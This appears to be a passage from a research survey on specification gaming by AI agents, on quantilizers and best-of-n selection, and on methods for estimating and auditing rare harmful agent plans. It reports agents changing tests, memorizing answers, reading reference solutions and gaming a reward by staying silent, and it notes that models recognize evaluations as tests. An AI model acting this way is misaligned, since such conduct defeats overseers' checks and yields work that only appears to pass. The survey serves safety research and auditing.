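Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. *SpecBench* measures every requirement that the visible tests fail to enforce, while the audit by Bhandari and colleagues counted only cheating in attempts that passed. A database whose features don't work together adds to a *SpecBench* gap, but it would probably fail on Terminal-Bench. Both studies found that deliberate exploits were rare.

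The selectors also had different information. AIDE and Autoresearch compare versions by their visible test scores, which a table of memorized answers raises. Bhandari's selectors saw a test score only if the agent produced one. They read the proposed commands and were told to choose genuine progress, so an action that edited a test would probably have looked suspicious. In the self-improvement study, a solution that worked only on the public data would have received a poor private grade.

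Task difficulty probably matters too, because a shortcut wins only if it outscores the genuine solutions. The real C compiler passed 53% of the visible tests, so the memorized table easily outscored it. On Terminal-Bench, the stronger model passed 73% of its attempts without selection, so a genuine solution was usually available and a shortcut could seldom outscore it. This would also explain why the *SpecBench* gaps are worst on the largest programs.

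None of the studies varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would run the same search twice on the same tasks, selecting once by visible tests and once by hidden ones, and compare the results on a third set that neither search had used. The third set is necessary because a hidden score becomes a proxy once it is used for selection. After 99 proposed rewrites, the winning private grade is likely to be somewhat too high, and Srikanth and colleagues had to use benchmarks that had played no part in the selection to get an unbiased estimate.

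## Whether choosing among human-like plans keeps an agent safe

The exploits in these studies succeeded because a scorer rated them above honest work. One proposed safeguard keeps the imperfect scorer but limits which plans it rates. If an agent chooses only among plans that a person might write, most should be ordinary, and few should exploit the scorer's errors.

### Searching every plan or sampling a few

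In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner considers an agent in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. If the actor searches every possible plan for the highest rating, it will find the plans that the grader overrates most. A more careful grader doesn't solve this, even if the grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years assessing each plan. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so there is probably some sequence of actions that would impair the assessors and make them give it an enormous rating.

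Turner's remedy is to build agents that value the intended result instead of the rating. In the discussion under the essay, Turner reported considering at most three plans in most planning sessions and putting most of the work into thinking of sensible ones. One commenter imagined using GPT-3 to write an essay praising a company. Sampling five essays and keeping the most positive would probably work, but searching all possible texts for the best combination of positive tone and probability under the model would more likely produce "good good good" for 600 tokens.

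Another commenter objected that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults, so a human-like search can also find dangerous ideas. Turner replied that other people usually design such ideas to deceive, but partly conceded the point.

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a more optimistic case. An earlier robot, rewarded for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it. A language agent receives the goal in English, and its model does not treat flipping the brick as stacking it. Its plans are also in English, so people can read them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast these plans with AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that expert commentators took for a mistake. In their two illustrative calculations, the estimated chance of a catastrophe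 caused by losing control of advanced AI falls from about 10% to 1.9% or 0.05%, but both results depend on how large they assume each reduction in risk to be.

An agent that selects among candidate plans still has a grader, even if its goal is written in English. Such a goal doesn't prevent every shortcut even without selection, since Bhandari and colleagues found a few in attempts that didn't use it. The safety argument therefore requires a language model that rarely proposes harmful plans and a selection rule that doesn't make those plans much more common.

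### Quantilizers and their guarantee

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a rule, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution γ, such as the plans people would make, weighted by how likely people are to make them. It ranks the plans by proxy score and picks at random, according to those weights, from the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the probability. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

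Let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer executes plan y. Above the cut-off, Q(y) = γ(y)/q, and below it, Q(y) = 0. A plan on the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than γ(y)/q. So for every plan

Q(y) ≤ γ(y) / q

Now let c(y) be the harm that plan y does and the proxy score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(y) c(y)

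The sum on the right is the expected harm from following γ, so quantilizing multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. If people choose a disastrous plan once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000, even if the scorer ranks it first.

MIRI also uses the rule to answer an objection to agents that accept any plan above a certain score. Such an agent might build a second agent that maximizes the score, since that plan would easily pass the threshold. A quantilizer does this at most 1/q times as often as an agent that samples directly from γ.

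Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score. If all that is known about the hidden harm is that its average under γ is k, then in the worst case all of it comes from one plan y. That plan does harm k/γ(y), so an agent that executes it with probability Q(y) does expected harm k × Q(y)/γ(y). The guarantee therefore depends on the largest factor by which the agent raises any plan's probability. If that factor may not exceed 1/q, the agent gets the highest average proxy score by multiplying the probabilities of the best-scoring plans by 1/q, starting with the best, until they sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

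An agent that always executes the single best plan has no useful guarantee, because that plan's probability under γ may be close to zero. *When to use quantilization* points out that a bonus for likely plans doesn't fix this, since the agent still chooses a single plan. The "good good good" essay is an example.

### Comparison with best-of-n

Best-of-n makes no plan more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so it has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The two rules can still behave differently within that limit. The table uses the running example, with the selector that ranks changing the test highest.

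| Largest increase allowed | Quantilizer: fixes the fault | Quantilizer: changes the test | Best-of-n: fixes the fault | Best-of-n: changes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 98% | 2% | 74% | 2% |
| 8 times | 92% | 8% | 91.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 times | 0% | 100% | 36.6% | 63.4% |

The quantilizer is clearly better with a limit of 2, because it never picks from the bottom half of the plans, while best-of-2 sometimes draws two bad ones. The quantilizer is worse with a limit of 100, because it follows the mistaken score more closely.

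An exact quantilizer needs the whole distribution. A variant of best-of-n approximates one by drawing N candidates and picking at random from the best qN, and the approximation improves as N grows.

### Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

The proof assumes that hidden harm is never negative, meaning that no plan turns out better than its score. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and half have a hidden harm of 1, so the average hidden harm is zero. If the scorer ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses a harmful plan. When hidden benefits can be as large as b, the guaranteed bound on expected harm rises by up to b(1 − q)/q. When hidden benefits have no limit, the agent must copy people exactly to keep any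 guarantee.

*When to use quantilization* argues that the realistic assumption is that a fully autonomous agent can do unlimited good or harm, because ordinary actions can have far-reaching consequences. A narrow task, such as fixing a test in a sandbox, comes closer to meeting the proof's assumptions.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward, and agents trained to maximize the score leaned until they fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. Carey had only 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games, which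 may be too few to learn from. The experiments are stronger evidence for limiting optimization than for choosing quantilizers over imitation.

### Are the proposals safe to begin with?

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution γ, so it gives little protection if γ is dangerous. Human-like proposals can be harmful, since people write about fraud and sabotage as well as honest work, and programmers sometimes change tests to hide faults. If 1% of proposals would do serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do serious harm every time.

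The selection rule can't compensate for a poor source of candidate actions. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-ranked options, offers no protection if most of those options are dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that quantilizers and best-of-k, among other decision rules, tend to seek power when the options come from a uniform distribution.

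The best reply is that a builder doesn't have to sample from all human text. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests prompting a model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. But Jermyn notes that the model might instead write as someone who only believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI imitating a good person. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the plans more useful and their possible side effects worse. Jermyn's example is a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

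Later training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also moves the model away from human text. Reinforcement learning can make long action sequences common that the base model would almost never complete, so the fact that people wrote the training data is weak evidence about what a trained agent will propose. Current models are also trained on agent tasks, and their prompts describe the tools they control, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed in 2023 that the language model would have no information that its output was driving an agent.

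Training on a flawed reward can make an agent less safe. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents in small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training reliably raised the reward, but safety did not improve and sometimes fell.

The mathematics requires only that γ rarely proposes harmful plans, not that it is human-like. A builder can therefore use a heavily trained model as γ and measure how often it proposes harmful plans. But the case for safety then depends on that measurement rather than on the model's resemblance to people.

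### A learned imitation in new situations

A model trained only to imitate trustworthy people is not the same as those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters in situations the training data doesn't cover.

An ideal imitator weighs every hypothesis about how people behave, and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to state it. One hypothesis is that people will continue to behave as before. Another is that they will do so only until some new event, then maximize reward by any means. The two agree on all past data, so no amount of it can rule out the switch. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. With Δ = 20, this ratio is about one in a million, even if no person would ever behave that way. A quantilizer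 with q = 0.01 could raise it to one in 10,000. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

The researchers looked for a similar weakness in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original model was also likely to stay silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

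Ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers would stay silent like this even less often than that. Choosing the best of 8 finished attempts can make a behavior at most eight times as likely. Selecting at every turn could come close to a 22,000-fold increase, because small increases accumulate.

The paper's remedy is a more cautious imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person it imitates, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If three plausible models of a programmer assign probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0 to changing the test, the imitator assigns 0. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, no action gets a higher probability than the person would give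 it, so a quantilizer's limit would then apply to the person's own behavior. Requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody can yet compute this imitator for a realistic task. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible.

### Many turns and harmless-looking steps

The guarantee covers a single choice, not the series of choices an agent makes. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. How poorly they behave depends on the kind of harm.

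If a single action can cause the disaster, the risk adds up over turns. Suppose the model proposes that action with probability at most one in a million, whatever the record contains. With q = 0.01, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per turn, or 0.4% over 40 turns.

If a disaster takes several unlikely steps, selecting at each step multiplies the increases in its probability, as happens when best-of-n selects at every turn. For a five-step plan with a one-in-10-billion chance, quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 can raise the chance to one in 100,000, while quantilizing over complete plans with the same q would raise it to at most one in a billion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops the whole-plan approach for simple environments by choosing a whole policy (a rule for acting in every situation) instead of separate actions. A language agent can do something similar by selecting among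 finished attempts, provided that none of them does lasting harm outside its sandbox.

Some harmful plans contain no unlikely steps. To investigate a bug, an agent might copy customer records into a test folder and later publish the folder with the rest of the project. Both steps are common in programming. If each has an independent probability of 30%, the leak has a probability of 9%, and even if selection can raise the whole plan's probability by at most ten times, the leak could still reach 90%. Readable plans help only if someone notices how the steps fit together. In an audit by Bhandari and colleagues, a selector approved a series of plausible steps that ended with the agent reading the reference solution.

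A limit on the whole plan would still work if the model rarely produced the complete harmful sequence. A builder has to test this by counting complete harmful sequences in test runs, because the individual actions would look normal.

### Is a safe quantilizer useful?

Jermyn doubts that quantilizers offer much even when they sample from a good source. A random good person is unlikely to take over the world, but also unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Selecting strongly enough to solve the chemistry problem also makes a takeover more likely. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

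Selection can indeed raise the probability of good and bad plans by the same factor, but the trade is worthwhile when good plans are much more common than disasters. Suppose an excellent plan has a probability of one in 1,000 and a disaster one in a million. Selection strong enough to make the excellent plan near certain leaves the disaster at no more than about one in 1,000, and weaker selection leaves it lower. If the excellent plan were as rare as the disaster, the guarantee would be useless. *When to use quantilization* similarly concludes that quantilizing beats imitation when some fairly common plans are substantially better than average.

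The number of samples required also limits strong selection. Picking from the top 1% takes about 100 draws per choice, and picking from the top millionth takes about a million. Jermyn therefore expects a larger or longer-trained model to be a better use of computation. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected plans, so that each later draw would take little computation. But each round of selection and training can multiply a plan's probability again. Two rounds of picking from the top 10% (q = 0.1) can make a plan 100 times as likely, and errors in training could increase that further.

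The drawback is less serious for current agents than Jermyn's examples suggest. In several of the experiments with per-turn selection, agents got most of the benefit from four to eight candidates, which is too few to make a very rare plan likely in a single choice.

Choosing among human-like plans may also limit what an agent can achieve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a model predicting human work can outperform the people in its training data, but can't go beyond what any conceivable human could do. In the discussion of Turner's essay, a commenter warned that an agent that searches harder would win in fair competition. Turner replied that such an agent wastes effort defending its own scorer against the plans it searches for. Who is right probably depends on the scorer. A much harder search is often worth the effort if a reliable proof checker scores the results, but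 it may only find plans that the scorer overrates if the scorer is a language model.

### The version that survives

If a model very rarely proposes seriously harmful plans, an agent that samples a few complete plans from it will rarely carry out a seriously harmful one, however bad its scorer is, because the sample will rarely contain one. The stronger claim that an agent is safe because its plans resemble human ones is unsound, since people's plans are sometimes harmful and a trained model's plans may not resemble them. The table applies the first claim to the main designs, assuming that trial runs have no effects outside a sandbox.

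| Design | How much selection can raise the chance of a rare harmful plan | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-proposal loop | Not at all, though every turn is another chance | Yes, if the model's own rate is low enough for the number of turns |
| Best of n finished attempts | At most n times | Yes, while n is small compared with the rarity of the harm |
| Quantilizer over whole plans | At most 1/q times | Yes, and extra draws don't raise the limit |
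| Best of n actions at every turn | At most n times per action, but nᵀ times for a sequence of T actions | Mainly for harm that a single action can cause |
| Long tree or evolutionary search that builds on earlier high scores | Often too much for the limit to be useful | No |
| Model trained further to maximize the score | No fixed limit | Only after new measurements of the trained model |

The argument covers accidents but not misuse. The philosopher Yum objects that agents that reliably follow instructions will also serve people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original paper claimed only that language agents reduce the risk of humans losing control. A quantilizer has the same limitation, because a malicious user's prompt changes γ.

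## Checking which plans a scaffold will generate and execute

The case for limited selection depends on how often the model proposes harmful plans and how often the selector picks them. An assessor can estimate both rates if the scaffold saves its candidates.

### The procedure

1. Fix the agent. Write down the exact model version, prompt, tools, temperature, top-p, selector, number of candidates and turn limit.
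2. Run the agent in a sandbox, on tasks like those it will face in use.
3. Save every candidate, including those the scaffold discards, with its score, the record that produced it, the selector's choice and the result. A log of executed actions alone omits seven eighths of what a best-of-8 agent generates.
4. Sort the candidates into kinds of plan by what they would do, such as fixing code, rerunning a command or changing a test.
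5. Calculate how often each kind occurs among the candidates and among the executed actions, with separate figures for early and late turns.
6. Compare the selector's picks with random picks from the same lists.
7. If the first runs were small, repeat them with the number of candidates and the trajectory length that the deployed agent will have.

Sorting the candidate plans usually requires a language model as the classifier, because a few hundred runs can produce tens of thousands of candidates. Missed plans are a worse problem than false alarms, because people can read the flagged plans and remove the false alarms, but nobody looks at the plans that weren't flagged. If the classifier misses a fifth of bad plans, a measured upper limit of 1% should be corrected to 1.25%. The assessor should therefore label a set of bad plans by hand and check how many the classifier catches.

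For the sixth step, suppose that 1,000 lists of eight candidates contain 80 test changes. Picking at random would select 10 of them on average. A selector that chose 40 evidently favors changing the test, and one that chose none probably avoids it, but a count of 6 or 14 could easily be due to chance. Bhandari and colleagues made the same comparison.

Candidates from the same run share much of their history, so they are not independent evidence. Error bars should be computed with each run as one observation.

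### What 300 clean samples establish

Suppose an assessor draws 300 independent samples and finds no bad plan. If 1% of plans were bad, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of plans are bad.

An agent that draws eight candidates at each of 40 turns draws 320 in all. At a rate of 1%, it generates at least one bad plan with probability 1 − 0.99³²⁰, or about 96%. A test that found nothing is thus compatible with an agent that generates a bad plan on nearly every long job. Whether the agent executes one depends on the selector:

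| When a bad plan is among the candidates, the selector | Chance of executing one in 40 turns |
|---|---|
| always picks it | 96% |
| picks at random from the list | 33% |
| picks it one time in 1,000 | 0.3% |

The assessor would need about 95,000 clean samples to show that the agent has at most a 1% chance of even generating a bad plan during a job. Three hundred complete runs produce 96,000 candidates, so testing whole runs takes about the same number of samples. Whole runs are the better test because they include the late turns, when the record may be full of failed attempts, and don't require assuming that every turn carries the same risk.

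#### Planting bad plans

If no bad plan appears in the samples, the log contains no evidence about how the selector would treat one. The assessor can test this by writing bad plans and inserting them into saved lists of real candidates. If the selector rejects the planted plan in all of 300 lists, the assessor can be 95% confident that it picks such plans less than about 1% of the time.

Combining the two results gives a much tighter limit. If the model's rate of bad plans is 1%, eight candidates contain 0.08 bad plans per turn on average, and the selector picks at most 1% of those. The chance of selecting a bad plan is therefore at most 0.08% per turn, or about 3% over 40 turns, compared with 96% when nothing is known about the selector. The combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, since either test could have produced too low a limit by chance.

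This calculation assumes that the selector is as likely to choose the planted plans as the ones the model would write. An assessor might plant a bare edit that deletes a check, while the model might include the same deletion in a long command that also does useful work. Planting real examples from other agents' logs would make the test more convincing.

### Forecasting from the riskiest tasks

Even 95,000 samples are too few for a widely used system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

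One way to estimate such risks is to extrapolate from tasks where the behavior is rare but measurable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the elicitation probability p of each query, which is the probability that a reply to that query shows the behavior. A query with p = 0.001 will usually look safe in a single test, but it carries far more risk than one with p = 10⁻⁹. They convert p into a score

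ψ = −log(−log p)

and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores nearly follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

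On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in n. Suppose the agent has at least a 0.01% chance of proposing to change the test on one coding task in 100, and at least a 0.1% chance on one in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the line continues, the chance is at least 2% on one task in 100,000. On such a task, a best-of-8 agent with a bad selector would change the test about 15% of the time.

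Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In a second set of tests, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for different jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as avoiding shutdown. The table compares the method's average error with that of a simpler forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

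| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful reply | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful reply, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

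An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones accounts for much of the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The error for misaligned answers was small partly because the probabilities were already high. It rose to 0.19 where no test prompt had produced a probability above 0.5.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a model can compute that without generating any text. For an agent's plan, the builder must estimate p by repeated sampling. A smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, with 100 or 500 replies to each query, had an average error of 0.17. Sampling takes a lot of compute, but the fit uses only the highest scores, so the builder can stop sampling early on tasks that look safe.

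#### When the line bends

The method assumes that the test and the deployment draw queries from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be wrong even when this holds. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that makes a model comply with harmful requests. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

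In a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until the line fits. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in a password-guarding game and a grid world with rare traps. The approach is promising for developers who can retrain their models. The more useful lesson for an assessor with a finished agent is to search deliberately for unusual kinds of task before trusting a forecast.

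### Making the rare plan common

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by sampling from a different model that produces the behavior more often, then correcting for the difference. If p(x) is the original model's probability of output x and q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate is the average of

p(x) / q(x) when x shows the behavior, and 0 otherwise

over samples from the altered model. Suppose an altered model changes the test half the time, and the original does so once in 10,000 decisions. Each test change then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 samples in 100 change the test, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, which is the correct 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of draws to find even a few examples.

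Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made their altered models by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward harmful replies. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show that a single sample per query can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always took the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

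The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

Long agent trajectories are harder because the ratio p(x)/q(x) is a product over every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% on each of 2,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the ratio is about 440 million. A few samples can then dominate the average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model to produce the event while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, such as the appearance of a particular token, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019,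 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

An altered model may also learn only one way of producing the behavior. If it always deletes a line from the test, while the original model more often changes the expected value, the estimate will be too low, and the samples may not reveal the problem.

#### Copying promising beginnings

The weighted ensemble method of Liu, Didier and colleagues does not use the altered model. It starts many outputs at once, gives each an equal weight, which is its share of the total probability, and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies outputs in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate of the event's probability is the total weight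 of the finished outputs that show it.

This estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, but bad groups make it useless in practice. In one test, the true probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and each run used 14,336 samples. With random groups, 91% of runs returned zero. With the best groups, the average over 40 runs was within a few percent of the true probability, but estimates from single runs still varied by more than that probability. The gain over ordinary sampling was only about twofold.

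All the text in the weighted ensemble comes from the original model, so the assessor can reuse the samples after changing the definition of the event. In a test with a widened definition, two methods built around the original event underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while the best versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 2%. This would help an assessor who discovers a new kind of shortcut halfway through a check. Applying the method to a live agent would require copying the environment at every pause, as tree search does.

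### Estimating without finding an example

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set out the problem of estimating how likely a language model is to produce a behavior, even when nobody can find an example of it. Wu and Hilton fed random text to models with one to four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They used 2³² samples to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls.

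Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. They assume that a search can find inputs that trigger the token, and that the assessor knows how likely each input is. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need an input that triggers the token. It records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the parts as independent, it recombines them into n² artificial activations and counts how many would produce the token. With 65,536 inputs, there are about four billion combinations.

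Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton say the order of the two approaches would reverse for a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, because finding an input with a particular output is infeasible but estimating that output's probability is easy.

The search methods in their comparison often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so the researchers adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an assessor wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test on the same models with an error measure that allows zeros and needs no adjustment. By that measure, quadratic logit decomposition was the strongest of the earlier methods, though it tended to overestimate.

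They also introduced an adaptive method that reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and start with many activations from it.
2. Score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Set a threshold that some of them pass, drop the rest, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
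5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token comes first.

The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold. If a tenth pass at each of seven stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁷.

The new method was the most accurate on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. An assessor worried about catastrophic actions might reasonably prefer that bias.

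The adaptive method relies on the fitted distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails for each coordinate, being accurate far out in the tails. Some of the activations it visits may also correspond to no possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate. Both papers cover only single tokens in tiny models, so neither provides a ready way to estimate how often an agent will carry out a plan.

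### Choosing the situations to test

Every rate in this procedure is an average over some set of tasks, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Its method needs only a model's replies, so it works on hosted models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method generates prompts from a fixed random process, keeps those with the most severe results, and varies them, raising the severity threshold in stages. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated how often models wrote excessively long replies. The estimates changed substantially with the process that generated the prompts, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in real use.

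An assessor needs realistic situations to estimate how often a behavior will occur in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take anonymized conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, keep the beginning of each, and have the new model write the next reply. The Decoder reports that this method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Outside researchers can start from public chat data instead, which Williams and colleagues found still gave useful information about misbehavior in production.

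An agent's builder can do the same with saved records by sampling new candidates at many turns of old runs. This tests late turns without rerunning the earlier ones. But the records reflect the old agent's choices, so a new model or selector may reach situations they don't contain. Replay also doesn't help find very rare plans, because it still uses ordinary sampling.

### What the logs can't show

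Even a complete log of candidates omits any option that the model considered and rejected in its reasoning. The assessor has to classify whole runs as well as individual candidates, because a sequence of ordinary steps can cause harm, such as a leak of customer records. A passing test in the log also does not establish that the work is sound, so *SpecBench* used held-out tests.

The agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason to replay real conversations, because models can generally recognize standard evaluations as tests. An agent could also recognize a sandbox as a test if the customer database is obviously fake.

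### When to repeat the check

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to produce a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the target's safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A builder who edits an agent's standing instructions can't assume that rates measured before the edit still hold.

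| Change | What remains valid | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The selector's results on planted plans, if the selector is a separate model | All proposal and execution rates |
| Prompt, tools, temperature or top-p | The selector's results on planted plans, if its own prompt is the same | All proposal and execution rates |
| Selector | The model's proposal rates from a given record | The selector's picks, and proposal rates late in a run if it chooses every turn |
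| Number of candidates, n | Rates for a single draw from a given record | Execution rates, and late proposal rates if selection happens every turn |
| Longer runs | Rates for the turns already tested | Rates for the added turns, and the total for a run |
| Kinds of task | Results for the old tasks | Everything on the new ones |
| Definition of a bad plan | The saved candidates | The classification |

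When only n increases, the n-times bound still gives a quick upper limit for a single choice. For a full run with selection at every turn, the builder has to measure again because the new choices also change what the model proposes later.
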